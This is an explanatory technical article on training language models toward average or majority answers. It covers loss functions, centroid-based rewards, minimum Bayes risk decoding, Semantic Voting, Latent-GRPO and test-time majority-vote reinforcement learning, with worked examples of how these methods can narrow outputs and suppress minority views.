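# Training language models toward average or consensus responses, and the narrowing of their outputs

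## What is an average response, and where does training use one?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of existing text. Further training, called post-training, then turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

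Some post-training methods use an average as the standard of a good answer. They reward a response for being near the middle of a set of sampled responses, for matching the majority answer, or for pleasing a pool of human judges whose differing judgments are combined into one number. A consensus target is a training target built by such averaging or voting.

If a question has one right answer, the majority answer from many attempts is often a decent guide to it. Averaging works less well when a prompt has several good answers, such as a request to suggest a name for a bakery or give an opinion on capital punishment. The average may then be an answer that nobody gave, or one real answer used to represent all the others. The statistics behind both outcomes long predates language models.

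### The loss function decides what a model learns

A loss function is a formula that turns the gap between a model's output and a training example into a penalty. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty small. Suppose that half of the good answers to a question are −1 and half are +1, and the model must give a single number x. Under squared error, the expected penalty is ½(x − 1)² + ½(x + 1)² = x² + 1, which is smallest at x = 0. The expected penalty there is 1, although none of the good answers is 0. It is 2 for answering +1, which is half of the good answers. So training on squared error produces 0, however much data it uses.

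With absolute error, the expected penalty is 1 for every x from −1 to +1, so an answer of 0 does as well as either real answer. With an all-or-nothing penalty (0 for a hit, 1 for a miss), an answer of 0 always misses, so the model does best by giving one of the real answers.

Log loss needs a different kind of output, a probability for each answer. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer that turned up. If the model puts probability q on +1, the expected penalty is −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = ½. The expected penalty is 0.69 for an even split and about 2.31 for putting 99% on +1. The differences between the four losses are clearer when the population is split unevenly.

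| Loss | What the model learns | Answers split 50/50 | 60% say +1, 40% say −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 0 | 0.2 |
| Absolute error | Median | Anything from −1 to +1 | +1 |
| All-or-nothing error | Mode | −1 or +1, a tie | +1 |
| Log loss | Whole distribution | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% |

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general rule for the mean and the median, with a caveat about the mode. On a continuous scale, an exact hit has probability zero, so the all-or-nothing penalty needs a tolerance. The best forecast is then the midpoint of the interval of that width that holds the most probability, and it approaches the mode only as the tolerance shrinks. This complication doesn't arise when answers are picked from a fixed list.

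Gneiting also ran a simulation to show how misleading scores can be when the loss doesn't match the summary being sought. Over 100,000 simulated daily values of a volatile asset, a statistician who knew the underlying process and always forecast the true mean had an average absolute error of 0.97. A pessimist who forecast 0.05 every day scored better, with an error of 0.96.

### Robot arms and blurred video

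Early work on neural networks found that a network can learn to output an average that matches none of the correct targets. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) showed that squared error splits into two parts: the squared distance between the network's output and the average of the correct targets for that input, and the variance of the targets around that average. Training can reduce only the first part, so a flexible network with enough data ends up outputting the average.

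Bishop's example was a two-link robot arm. The network receives a target position for the hand and returns two joint angles. The arm can reach many positions with the elbow either up or down. Averaging those two solutions always straightens the arm completely, which puts the hand at the outer edge of its reach regardless of the target.

To fix this, Bishop had the network output a blend of bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight, and trained it with the continuous version of log loss. With two curves, the network can represent both elbow positions, and a controller can pick the more probable one. On 1,000 test positions, the typical (root-mean-square) error fell from 0.0578 to 0.0053, for an arm of total length 1.

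The same paper describes a case where averaging is harmless. If the answer +1 is coded as the pair (1, 0) and the answer −1 as (0, 1), the mean over an evenly divided population is (½, ½), which correctly gives the probability of each answer. Averaging these labels preserves all the information that was lost by averaging the answers themselves. A language model outputs probabilities over tokens, so ordinary training on log loss does not inherently push it towards a textual equivalent of the straightened arm.

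Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, trained networks to predict the next frame of a clip. If a pixel can take two values with equal probability, expected squared error is lowest at the value halfway between them, even when that value hardly ever occurs. Across a whole frame, these averages produce visible blur. On the moving parts of 378 test clips, the network trained with squared error scored 27.6 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to the true frame, while repeating the last frame scored 28.6. Training with absolute error raised the network's score to 28.7, and adding a penalty on mismatched contrast between neighbouring pixels raised it to 29.4.

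The largest improvement came from adding adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell real frames from predicted ones. That network can easily detect an average of two futures, so the training pushes predictions towards a future that could really happen. The combined method scored 31.5, though some of that gain may come from additional training on larger image patches. Even without the blur, a predicted frame shows only one of the two futures.

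### What can stand in for an average of texts

Unlike pixel values, sentences such as "yes" and "no" have no arithmetic mean, so any method that aims at an average response has to substitute something else for the mean.

One substitute is the centroid, which is the mean of a set of embeddings. An embedding is a vector that represents a text, and texts that a model treats as similar have embeddings close together. Like the 0 in the example, a centroid need not correspond to any actual text. *Silence the Judge* (2026) describes a method that rewards sampled responses for closeness to a centroid computed from the model's internal states.

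A medoid is the response with the highest average similarity to the others in its set, so unlike a mean, it is always an actual response. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a similar method to choose among finished answers. It clusters the embeddings of sampled responses and returns the response nearest the centroid of the dominant cluster. The user never sees responses from the smaller clusters.

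When answers can be matched exactly, as in multiple choice, a vote is enough to find the consensus. The simplest version rewards every response that agrees with the majority and no others. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding* (2026) also reserves a small share of the reward for less popular answers, on the grounds that some are plausible.

A written synthesis is a new text composed from several others. Training rarely uses pure examples, and the closest practice merges the criteria for marking answers instead of the answers themselves. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), a method for open-ended medical questions, three commercial models each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a good answer. The method combines these into one consensus rubric, which a judge uses to mark eight sampled responses.

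The last type is the pooled score, which combines many people's judgments of a response into a single number. If 60% of people favor one answer to a question and 40% favor a sharply different one, the centroid falls between the two answers, somewhat nearer the majority's. The medoid and the vote both return the majority's answer. A synthesis can report both positions if its writer chooses to. A pooled score ranks one answer above the other and does not record who disagreed.

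### Four training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining, log loss on each token. If 60% of the examples for a prompt give one answer and 40% another, the best-fitting model gives both in those proportions. SFT therefore doesn't itself average the responses, although a developer can choose examples that are already consensus answers.

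A model that faithfully copies what people write also copies their mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model should learn about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Preference training is meant partly to select which of the responses a model has learned it should give.

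Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best known of them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI gave the method its familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. The contractors ranked model outputs for a further 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a number meant to predict human preference. The usual assumption is that a judge prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

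Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make the following quantity large:

average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the starting point, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and that inputs on which people disagree needed more study.

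Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective's exact solution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this formula expresses the reward in terms of the ratio of trained to reference probabilities. A developer can then train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

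*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question, 64 in that work, and scores them all. It then subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. The mean is a baseline, not a consensus target. Training makes responses that score above it more probable and does not reinforce those that score exactly at it. GRPO trains towards consensus only when the score itself measures agreement, but it can still concentrate outputs when the score measures something else. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the majority answer among several samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct.

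Current recipes use these methods in sequence. Lambert describes several from 2026 that also train specialist models separately and then distill their skills into one final model, which learns from the specialists as teachers.

### Where the average enters and what it can cost

Averaging can enter training at three places. One is the target response, when a centroid or a majority vote defines what counts as a good answer. *Silence the Judge* fits here because it averages responses, although it applies the resulting centroid through a reward. Another is the reward itself, when a single score has to represent annotators who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning then implicitly applies the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how many pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters.

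The last place where averaging can enter is the optimised policy (the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, argue that the KL penalty makes a model overweight majority opinions, whereas Rafailov and colleagues credit the same penalty with preserving diversity. The right fix depends on where the averaging happens. Optimising less strongly cannot restore an opinion that the reward already scores lowest, and a better reward model does not help a model whose training labels came from a majority vote.

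Training toward average responses could cause three distinct losses, in output diversity, minority views and calibration. Output diversity is how much the responses to one prompt differ in wording, meaning or position. Minority views are the positions that fewer people hold, and a model can lose them while its wording stays diverse if it phrases the majority opinion in many ways. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model states or implies match the actual frequencies.

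A language model can lose variety in its answers to survey questions and still give a calibrated account of public opinion. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) covers 100 opinion items with known results from the American public. In one condition, the model answers each item under 100 different demographic personas, one call at a time, and the experimenters pool the answers. In the other, a single call asks for the percentages directly. The directly requested percentages are accurate, but the persona answers vary less than the public's.

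Missing knowledge cannot explain all of this. In the opinion tasks of *Sample What You Say* (2026), the prompt gives the target probability of every option to three decimals, yet small models still drew answers in the wrong proportions. On questions from a global opinion survey, the median gap between the target and sampled proportions was 0.26 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 0 is a perfect match. Training to sample in the stated proportions reduced the gap to 0.03, so the loss is largely reversible, at least in small models.

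Averaging may not be the only cause of narrow outputs. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), Llama-3 answered heads in all 660 coin flips at ordinary sampling settings. People who make up coin-flip sequences also start with heads more than 80% of the time, so the training text probably favored heads before post-training began.

*BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tasks, confirms that most general-purpose models describe a population more accurately than they imitate it, but also finds that models that are good at one tend to be good at the other. The clearest exceptions are models built to predict human behaviour, which imitate a population better than they describe it. Centaur-70B ranked second at producing a realistic spread of individual answers and last at stating what the spread was.

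## How does a reward for closeness to the embedding centroid work?

A method that rewards typical responses has to measure how similar two texts are. It usually does this with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If every embedding has length 1, it equals the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

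### Average similarity and the centroid

Take n responses with unit-length embeddings e₁, …, eₙ, and let e be the embedding of the response to score. Its average similarity to the set is

(e · e₁ + … + e · eₙ) / n = e · (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n = e · c

where c is the centroid. A response's average similarity to the whole set therefore equals its inner product with a single vector, and n comparisons become one. If the response belongs to the set, the sum includes its similarity to itself. That is 1 for every member, so leaving it out does not change the ranking. The medoid is then the response whose embedding points most nearly in the centroid's direction.

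Suppose a model answers a question about a proposed road toll ten times. Six answers support the toll and have the embedding (1, 0), and four oppose it and have the embedding (0, 1). The centroid is (0.6, 0.4), so each supporting answer scores 0.6 and each opposing answer scores 0.4. A simple vote would rank the two positions in the same order.

The centroid score and the vote differ on a hybrid, such as an answer that supports the toll for lorries only. If its embedding lies at 45 degrees to both positions, its coordinates are about (0.71, 0.71), and it scores 0.71 × 0.6 + 0.71 × 0.4 = 0.71. This is higher than the score of either real position, although none of the ten answers was a hybrid. The hybrid would score the same for any split, because it is equally similar to both sides. The majority position scores higher only if it makes up more than 71% of the answers. Embeddings of texts on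 one topic usually lie closer together than a right angle, which raises that threshold slightly, towards 75%.

But training can reward only the responses a model samples. If the model never writes a hybrid, the majority position earns the highest reward.

The average score of the ten answers is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is the squared length of the centroid. With unit-length embeddings, this equals 1 minus the mean squared distance from the embeddings to the centroid, which is 0.48 here. The average can reach 1 only if all the responses share one embedding. Raising the average score of a model's own samples therefore requires reducing their spread, so the objective inherently causes some loss of output diversity.

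### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Researchers were selecting the most typical output long before they used typicality as a training signal. Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples many candidate outputs and returns the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. The "risk" is the expected penalty for choosing an output when the right one is unknown, and the method estimates it by treating the samples as the possible right outputs. It works with any measure of similarity, and with cosine similarity it computes the same score as in the toll example. *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) reports that speech-recognition researchers were using the method by 2000 and machine-translation researchers by 2004.

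The main alternative is to search for the single most probable output. Deguchi's team compared the two methods on translating three languages to and from English. The most probable translations scored 75.4 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, while the consensus choice among 1,024 samples scored 82.2. The test favored the consensus method because that method also used COMET to measure similarity.

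Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that, under certain assumptions, the method with n samples approaches the optimal choice, the output with the highest expected similarity to what people would write, at a rate of 1/√n. Quadrupling the samples halves the bound on the shortfall. If people divide six to four over the toll, more samples only give a more precise estimate of that divided population's centre.

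Scoring N candidates against each other takes N² comparisons. Deguchi and colleagues reduced this by grouping the embeddings into 64 clusters and comparing each candidate only with the 64 centroids. The scoring step ran 5.7 times faster, with almost no loss of quality. With a single cluster, the method compares each candidate with the mean of all the embeddings. This shortcut is exact for cosine similarity but only approximate for COMET, which passes the embeddings through a nonlinear network.

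When the candidates came from nine different translation models, a single centroid scored 0.5 points below the full comparison, while 16 or more centroids, one per cluster, beat it. Deguchi and colleagues suggest that a plain average is biased when the candidates fall into several distinct groups. Their method gives every cluster equal weight, whatever its size. With two clusters in the toll example, the supporting and opposing answers would each score 0.5, but the hybrid would still score 0.71.

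### Training a model to produce the consensus directly

Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates and compares many outputs every time someone uses the model. Developers can avoid this extra computation by distilling the procedure, which means training the model to write the consensus output on the first attempt. Earlier versions of this distillation either fine-tuned a model on the selected outputs or used the consensus ranking to build DPO pairs.

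*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-GRPO, a version of GRPO in which each sampled response's reward is its average similarity to the group. BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, compares every pair of responses. The method needs no reference answers or human comparisons. The team also set the weight of the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective held the model near its starting point.

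The experiments covered translation from English into three languages with two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The average COMET score rose from 0.616 to 0.719, slightly above the 0.711 that minimum Bayes risk decoding reached by generating 32 outputs per input. Training on random rewards raised the score only to 0.638, so only a small part of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself. COMET was not the training signal here, which makes the comparison more convincing than a test on BLEURT would be.

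Having each model grade its own responses worked almost as well, scoring 0.714, but the score fell to 0.465 with a different grading prompt. C-GRPO doesn't use a grading prompt, but it does rely on a similarity measure, and its designers warn that it may reproduce that measure's flaws.

Results were less consistent for summaries. On a set of news articles, Llama's score for overlap with human-written summaries rose from 0.362 to 0.410, and Mistral's rose from 0.231 to 0.247. The two smallest Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, got worse.

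C-GRPO can outperform the decoding procedure it imitates because it changes what the model writes, while decoding can only choose among the original model's samples. As average quality rose during training, the variance of the outputs' quality scores fell. This can happen when a model stops producing bad translations, so the lower variance alone does not show that good alternatives disappeared.

### Semantic Voting

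Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, used similarity to create pseudo-labels for translation and summarisation, where good answers rarely match word for word and a vote on exact answers would fail. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a prompt.
2. A small separate model turns each response into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings, and the method keeps only the largest cluster.
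4. Each response in that cluster receives its average cosine similarity to the others.
5. The responses with the highest and lowest scores become the preferred and rejected halves of a DPO pair.

Suppose 64 answers about the toll split in the same 60/40 proportion and the algorithm separated the two positions. The method would discard the opposing answers before scoring, so the DPO pair would contain two supporting answers, one typical and one unusual. Training would never reward opposition to the toll, though it would not directly penalize it either.

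Without clustering, an opposing answer would have the lowest average similarity and would become the rejected response. When Jiang and colleagues left clustering out, Qwen-1.5B did as well or slightly better, while Llama-1B did worse, probably because it produces more off-topic responses, which clustering removes. They also tried taking the preferred response from the largest cluster and the rejected one from the smallest. That version did much worse, so being in a small cluster was not a reliable sign of low quality.

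The full method improved performance on nearly every combination of six models and six tasks, and it avoided the collapses that sometimes occurred when models judged their own work or trained on their own confidence. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses nearly always reduced performance below that of the untrained model, which supports the choice of signal. But typicality was only a weak guide to quality. For each prompt, the team compared the similarity ranking with one from a trained translation scorer. The correlations ranged from about 0.10 to 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and random rankings stayed near 0.01.

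The size of the gain varied greatly between models. These are the summarisation results for the two largest, measured by ROUGE-L, which counts overlap with a reference summary:

| Model | News: before | News: after | Medical: before | Medical: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 16.44 | 20.69 | 18.81 | 29.63 |
| Llama-8B | 20.68 | 20.72 | 29.48 | 29.69 |

Llama-8B performed about as well before training as Qwen-7B did after it, so it may have had less room to improve. Formatting may also explain part of the difference. The prompts required each final answer to appear inside a marked box, and Qwen-7B tended to reason at such length that it could reach its token limit before writing one. The team raised Qwen-7B's limit from 512 to 800 tokens to reduce these failures. Every response used in training had a readable box, so training may have taught Qwen-7B both to finish its answers and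 to write better summaries.

Jiang and colleagues measured output diversity, but only for Qwen-7B. Vocabulary barely changed. On German translation, the ratio of distinct words to total words went from 86.4% to 86.1%. The spread of the embeddings fell on all six tasks, for example from 22.4 to 17.8 on German translation and from 33.2 to 29.7 on news summaries. The centroid identity predicts this pattern. A narrower range of translations may do little harm if the discarded ones were mistakes, but the measurement cannot distinguish mistakes from good alternatives.

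The team considers the loss of variety minor, because developers rarely repeat self-training over many rounds and can raise the sampling temperature to restore it. But a higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely throughout a response, and in the same experiments, very high temperatures made responses less coherent.

*CEC-Zero* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a related reward to Chinese spelling correction. It also finds the largest cluster of sampled answers and rewards each answer for closeness to that cluster's centroid. But it creates its exercises by corrupting clean sentences, so each has a known correct answer. A second part of the reward measures similarity to that correct answer, which matters when most samples share the same mistake.

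Lin and colleagues also offer a proof that the reward identifies correct answers. The proof assumes that at least one cluster contains only valid corrections, but the reward uses the largest cluster, which could still contain invalid ones.

### Latent-GRPO

Latent-GRPO, the method in *Silence the Judge*, uses the hidden state of each response's last token, an internal vector that the model already computes while writing, so it needs no separate embedding model. This vector is meant to summarise the reasoning that led to the answer.

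For each prompt, the model writes eight responses. Latent-GRPO scales their hidden states to length 1 and takes the mean, also scaled to length 1, as a first centroid. It then repeats this update up to five times:

1. Measure the distance d from each response to the centroid.
2. Set σ to the standard deviation of those distances.
3. Give each response a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), a Gaussian curve that falls steeply with distance.
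4. Replace the centroid with the weighted mean, scaled to length 1.

The reward is the negative of the distance to the final centroid, rescaled so that the closest response gets 1 and the farthest gets 0. For unit-length vectors, squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so ranking responses by closeness to the centroid gives the same order as ranking them by similarity to it. The repeated weighting is meant to keep a few stray responses from pulling the centroid away from the main group.

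In the toll example, the first centroid is 0.58 from the supporting answers and 0.94 from the opposing ones. With σ = 0.18, each supporting answer gets about 6,000 times the weight of an opposing one. After one step, the four opposing answers' combined share of the weight falls from 0.4 to about 0.0001, and the "centroid" is now the majority's position.

Later steps partly reverse this. Once the centroid is close to the majority answers, the distances differ more, so σ grows and the curve becomes less steep. The opposing answers' share of the weight rises back to about 0.06, and the centroid settles within four degrees of the majority's position.

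With only two positions, this reweighting doesn't affect the rewards, because the final rescaling gives the majority 1 and the minority 0 regardless. The reweighting makes a large difference if the model also samples one hybrid at 45 degrees, as these calculated rewards show.

| Responses in the group | Centroid | Supports toll | Opposes toll | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for, 4 against | Plain mean | 1 | 0 | – |
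| 6 for, 4 against | After five updates | 1 | 0 | – |
| 6 for, 4 against, 1 hybrid | Plain mean | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 for, 4 against, 1 hybrid | After five updates | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The first centroid lies between the two groups of responses, so the hybrid is the response closest to it. The hybrid gets 84% of the weight in the first update, and the centroid then moves to it. The procedure is designed to ignore outliers, but here it treats the other ten responses as outliers. In practice, this depends on whether the hidden state of a real compromise answer lies between those of the two positions. *Silence the Judge* tests the method on reasoning problems and leaves open-ended writing to future work.

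### The evidence for Latent-GRPO

The method relies on the claim that correct solutions cluster more tightly than wrong ones. The main demonstration uses 1,000 responses to one problem from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. GPT-4o judged 913 of them correct and 34 incorrect. The average distance from the centroid was 0.249 for the correct responses and 1.029 for the incorrect ones.

On the GSM8K problem, picking a response at random would yield a correct one 91% of the time. A 91% majority will usually lie close to the centroid of all the responses, whether it is right or wrong. This example therefore cannot show what happens in the harder case, where most responses share the same wrong answer. Plots for other problems, models and datasets show a similar pattern, but each covers a single problem. The team also reports that the response closest to the centroid matched an external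 judge's top choice in up to 85% of groups.

The accuracy results are more persuasive, with one strange exception. The team compared Latent-GRPO with two versions of GRPO, one using GPT-4o as judge and the other using a rule that checks answers against the known solution. MATH is a set of harder competition problems.

| Dataset and model | GPT-4o judge | Rule with known answers | Latent-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
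| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 53.5% | 58.4% | 61.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B | 64.2% | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 79.9% | 82.3% |
| MATH, Qwen3-0.6B | 52.9% | 55.6% | 58.5% |
| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8% | 42.1% | 78.5% |
| MATH, Qwen3-4B | 77.4% | 62.6% | 77.5% |

On MATH, the rule-based method scored lower with the 1.7B model than with the smaller 0.6B one, and *Silence the Judge* does not explain why. A fault in that baseline, such as a checker that rejected correct answers in an unfamiliar format, would make Latent-GRPO's 36-point lead with that model meaningless. The same doubt applies to its 15-point lead with the 4B model. In the other four comparisons, Latent-GRPO leads by a more plausible two to three points.

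Latent-GRPO also trained about twice as fast as the version with a GPT-4o judge, but the experiment limited that judge to two queries per second. The rule-based method took almost exactly as long as Latent-GRPO.

In a further test, the models were trained on a mixture of reasoning problems and compared with their original versions on five other benchmarks. The average score rose from 78.5 to 81.9 for the 4B model and from 59.1 to 61.6 for the 1.7B model, but fell from 39.5 to 37.2 for the 0.6B model, which lost ten points on one set of mathematics problems.

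The reweighting seems to help on problems with one right answer. On GSM8K, it scored four to five points higher than a plain mean at every model size. *Silence the Judge* credits part of the method's success to its continuous rewards, which distinguish between degrees of closeness. But when Jiang and colleagues used similarity scores as rewards in GRPO, results fluctuated from run to run until they reduced the scores to five levels. This suggests that many of the fine distinctions were noise.

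*Silence the Judge* reports no measure of output diversity, before or after training. Its accuracy figures cannot show whether the trained models still solve problems in several different ways.

### Embeddings can confuse opposite opinions

Every method in this section assumes that texts with similar embeddings give similar answers. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested that assumption on political and social opinions. One example starts with a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. An ordinary embedding model gave this statement a similarity of 0.87 to a version with two words changed to reverse its meaning, but only 0.82 to a statement that agreed with it in different words.

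To test systematically whether embedding models track opinion rather than wording, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 875 statements by real participants in online deliberations. It rewrote each statement twice, once keeping the opinion but changing the wording, and once reversing the opinion but keeping most of the wording. An embedding model passed if it placed the agreeing version closer to the original than the opposing one. Four widely used models passed 48%, 27%, 8% and 6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

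These examples are deliberately difficult. Ordinary opinions are easier because people who agree often use similar words. Even so, when Blair and colleagues used 25 existing embedding models to predict which of two statements a participant would prefer, average accuracy was only 53% to 65%.

The problem also occurs outside political arguments. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grant funding. Adding "very well" to "may be available" produced a sentence with a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

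A centroid reward barely distinguishes opposite positions when their embeddings are this similar. If the two sides of the toll question had a similarity of 0.87, the supporting answers would score 0.948 and the opposing ones 0.922. Differences in wording could easily outweigh that gap of 0.026 and determine which answer counts as typical. A clustering step might also put both sides in one cluster. GRPO would then magnify any remaining differences in score, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

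This weakness seems to matter much less for translation, since all the candidates are attempts to express the same meaning. Jiang and colleagues obtained almost the same translation gains with Qwen-1.5B when they replaced their usual embedding model with one from the BGE family, which includes the model that passed only 6% of the reversed-opinion tests. Blair and colleagues did not test the hidden states that Latent-GRPO uses, so it is unknown whether Latent-GRPO can separate opposing opinions.

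The embeddings contain information about opinions, but cosine similarity mixes it with information about wording and style. Fine-tuning the best of the four models on artificial examples in which opinion and wording conflict raised its pass rate from 48% to 80%. Its accuracy on participants' real preferences rose only from 65.2% to 68.6%.

Blair and colleagues got better results by learning from participants' votes on each topic. They used the votes to find the 20 directions in the embedding that best predicted agreement, and reached 77.6% accuracy on real preferences. With about 50 labelled comparisons per topic, this approach outperformed the fine-tuned model. A centroid reward could use the same correction, but it would then need the human judgments that Semantic Voting and Latent-GRPO were designed to avoid.

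## What happens when a model is trained on its own majority answer?

When final answers can be matched exactly, a simple vote finds the consensus. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used that vote as a training signal. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
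3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the responses, and the next round starts from the updated model.

"Test-time" means that the model trains on the same questions that will test it, but without the answers.

### How much accuracy improves

Zuo and colleagues trained models separately on each of four benchmarks. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table gives the average accuracy of a single response, in percent, before and after training.

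| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The accuracy of the initial majority vote didn't limit these gains. On AMC, single responses from a trained 1.5B model were over 20 points more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote. The pseudo-labels come from the current model, so they can improve as it does. On MATH-500, training on majority answers worked almost as well as training on the correct answers.

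The gains also carry over to new problems. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used the majority reward to train only about 100,000 added parameters. Training on MATH-500 raised its accuracy on 4,500 other problems from 46.3% to 70.9%, so the model had not merely memorised answers.

Such a small change probably brings out an ability the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.9% on MATH-500 with single answers and 73.4% with a majority vote. Training raised its single-answer score to 76.7%, only slightly above the earlier majority-vote score.

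Some of the improvement may also come from learning to finish answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 22.3% on the hardest, a surprisingly small gap. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on those problems to 71.2%, which suggests that many of the original failures were unfinished or badly formatted answers.

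### The arithmetic of voting

The case for majority labels rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If a question has two possible answers and each of 25 independent votes has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 85% of the time. With 101 votes, this rises to about 98%. But if each vote has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 15% of the time with 25 votes and about 2% with 101.

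With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. What matters is the margin Δ, the probability of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival. For G independent samples and K possible answers, Vakada and colleagues give this bound when Δ is positive:

probability of a wrong pseudo-label ≤ (K − 1) · exp(−GΔ²/2)

In the 60/40 example, Δ is 0.2, so the bound for 25 votes is 0.61, four times the actual error of 0.15. The formula is more useful for showing that halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

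Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of wrong labels. A small sample may favor an answer that is not the model's most probable one, an error that becomes exponentially rarer with more samples. Or the model's most probable answer may itself be wrong, in which case more samples make the vote more likely to choose it. Without outside information, a developer generally cannot distinguish a confident wrong majority from a right one.

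The jury theorem also assumes that the voters don't share their mistakes. Repeated samples from one model are independent draws, but they all come from the same knowledge and misconceptions. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on half of its two-answer questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 60%, but a vote of 25 samples is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second. Voting therefore lowers its accuracy to 51%, whereas the theorem would predict 85% for 25 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time.

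### The feedback loop

Unlike voting alone, training on the majority answer changes the model and therefore its next vote. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derived the effect of one round from the exact solution that DPO also starts from. With a majority reward, full optimisation multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/β) before rescaling, though real updates make only part of this change.

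Suppose each round doubles the weight of the majority answer. On question A, the right answer starts at 40% of responses and the most common wrong answer at 30%. On question B, these two shares are reversed. The remaining 30% of responses to each question are spread over many other wrong answers. If the vote always selects the leading answer, the model's accuracy changes as follows.

| Round | Question A | Question B | Average |
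|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 39% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 43% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 46% |
| 4 | 91% | 4% | 48% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 49% |

Average accuracy rises by 14 points, but the model almost stops giving the right answer to question B. The chance that 16 attempts at B include at least one right answer falls from more than 99% at the start to 30% after five rounds.

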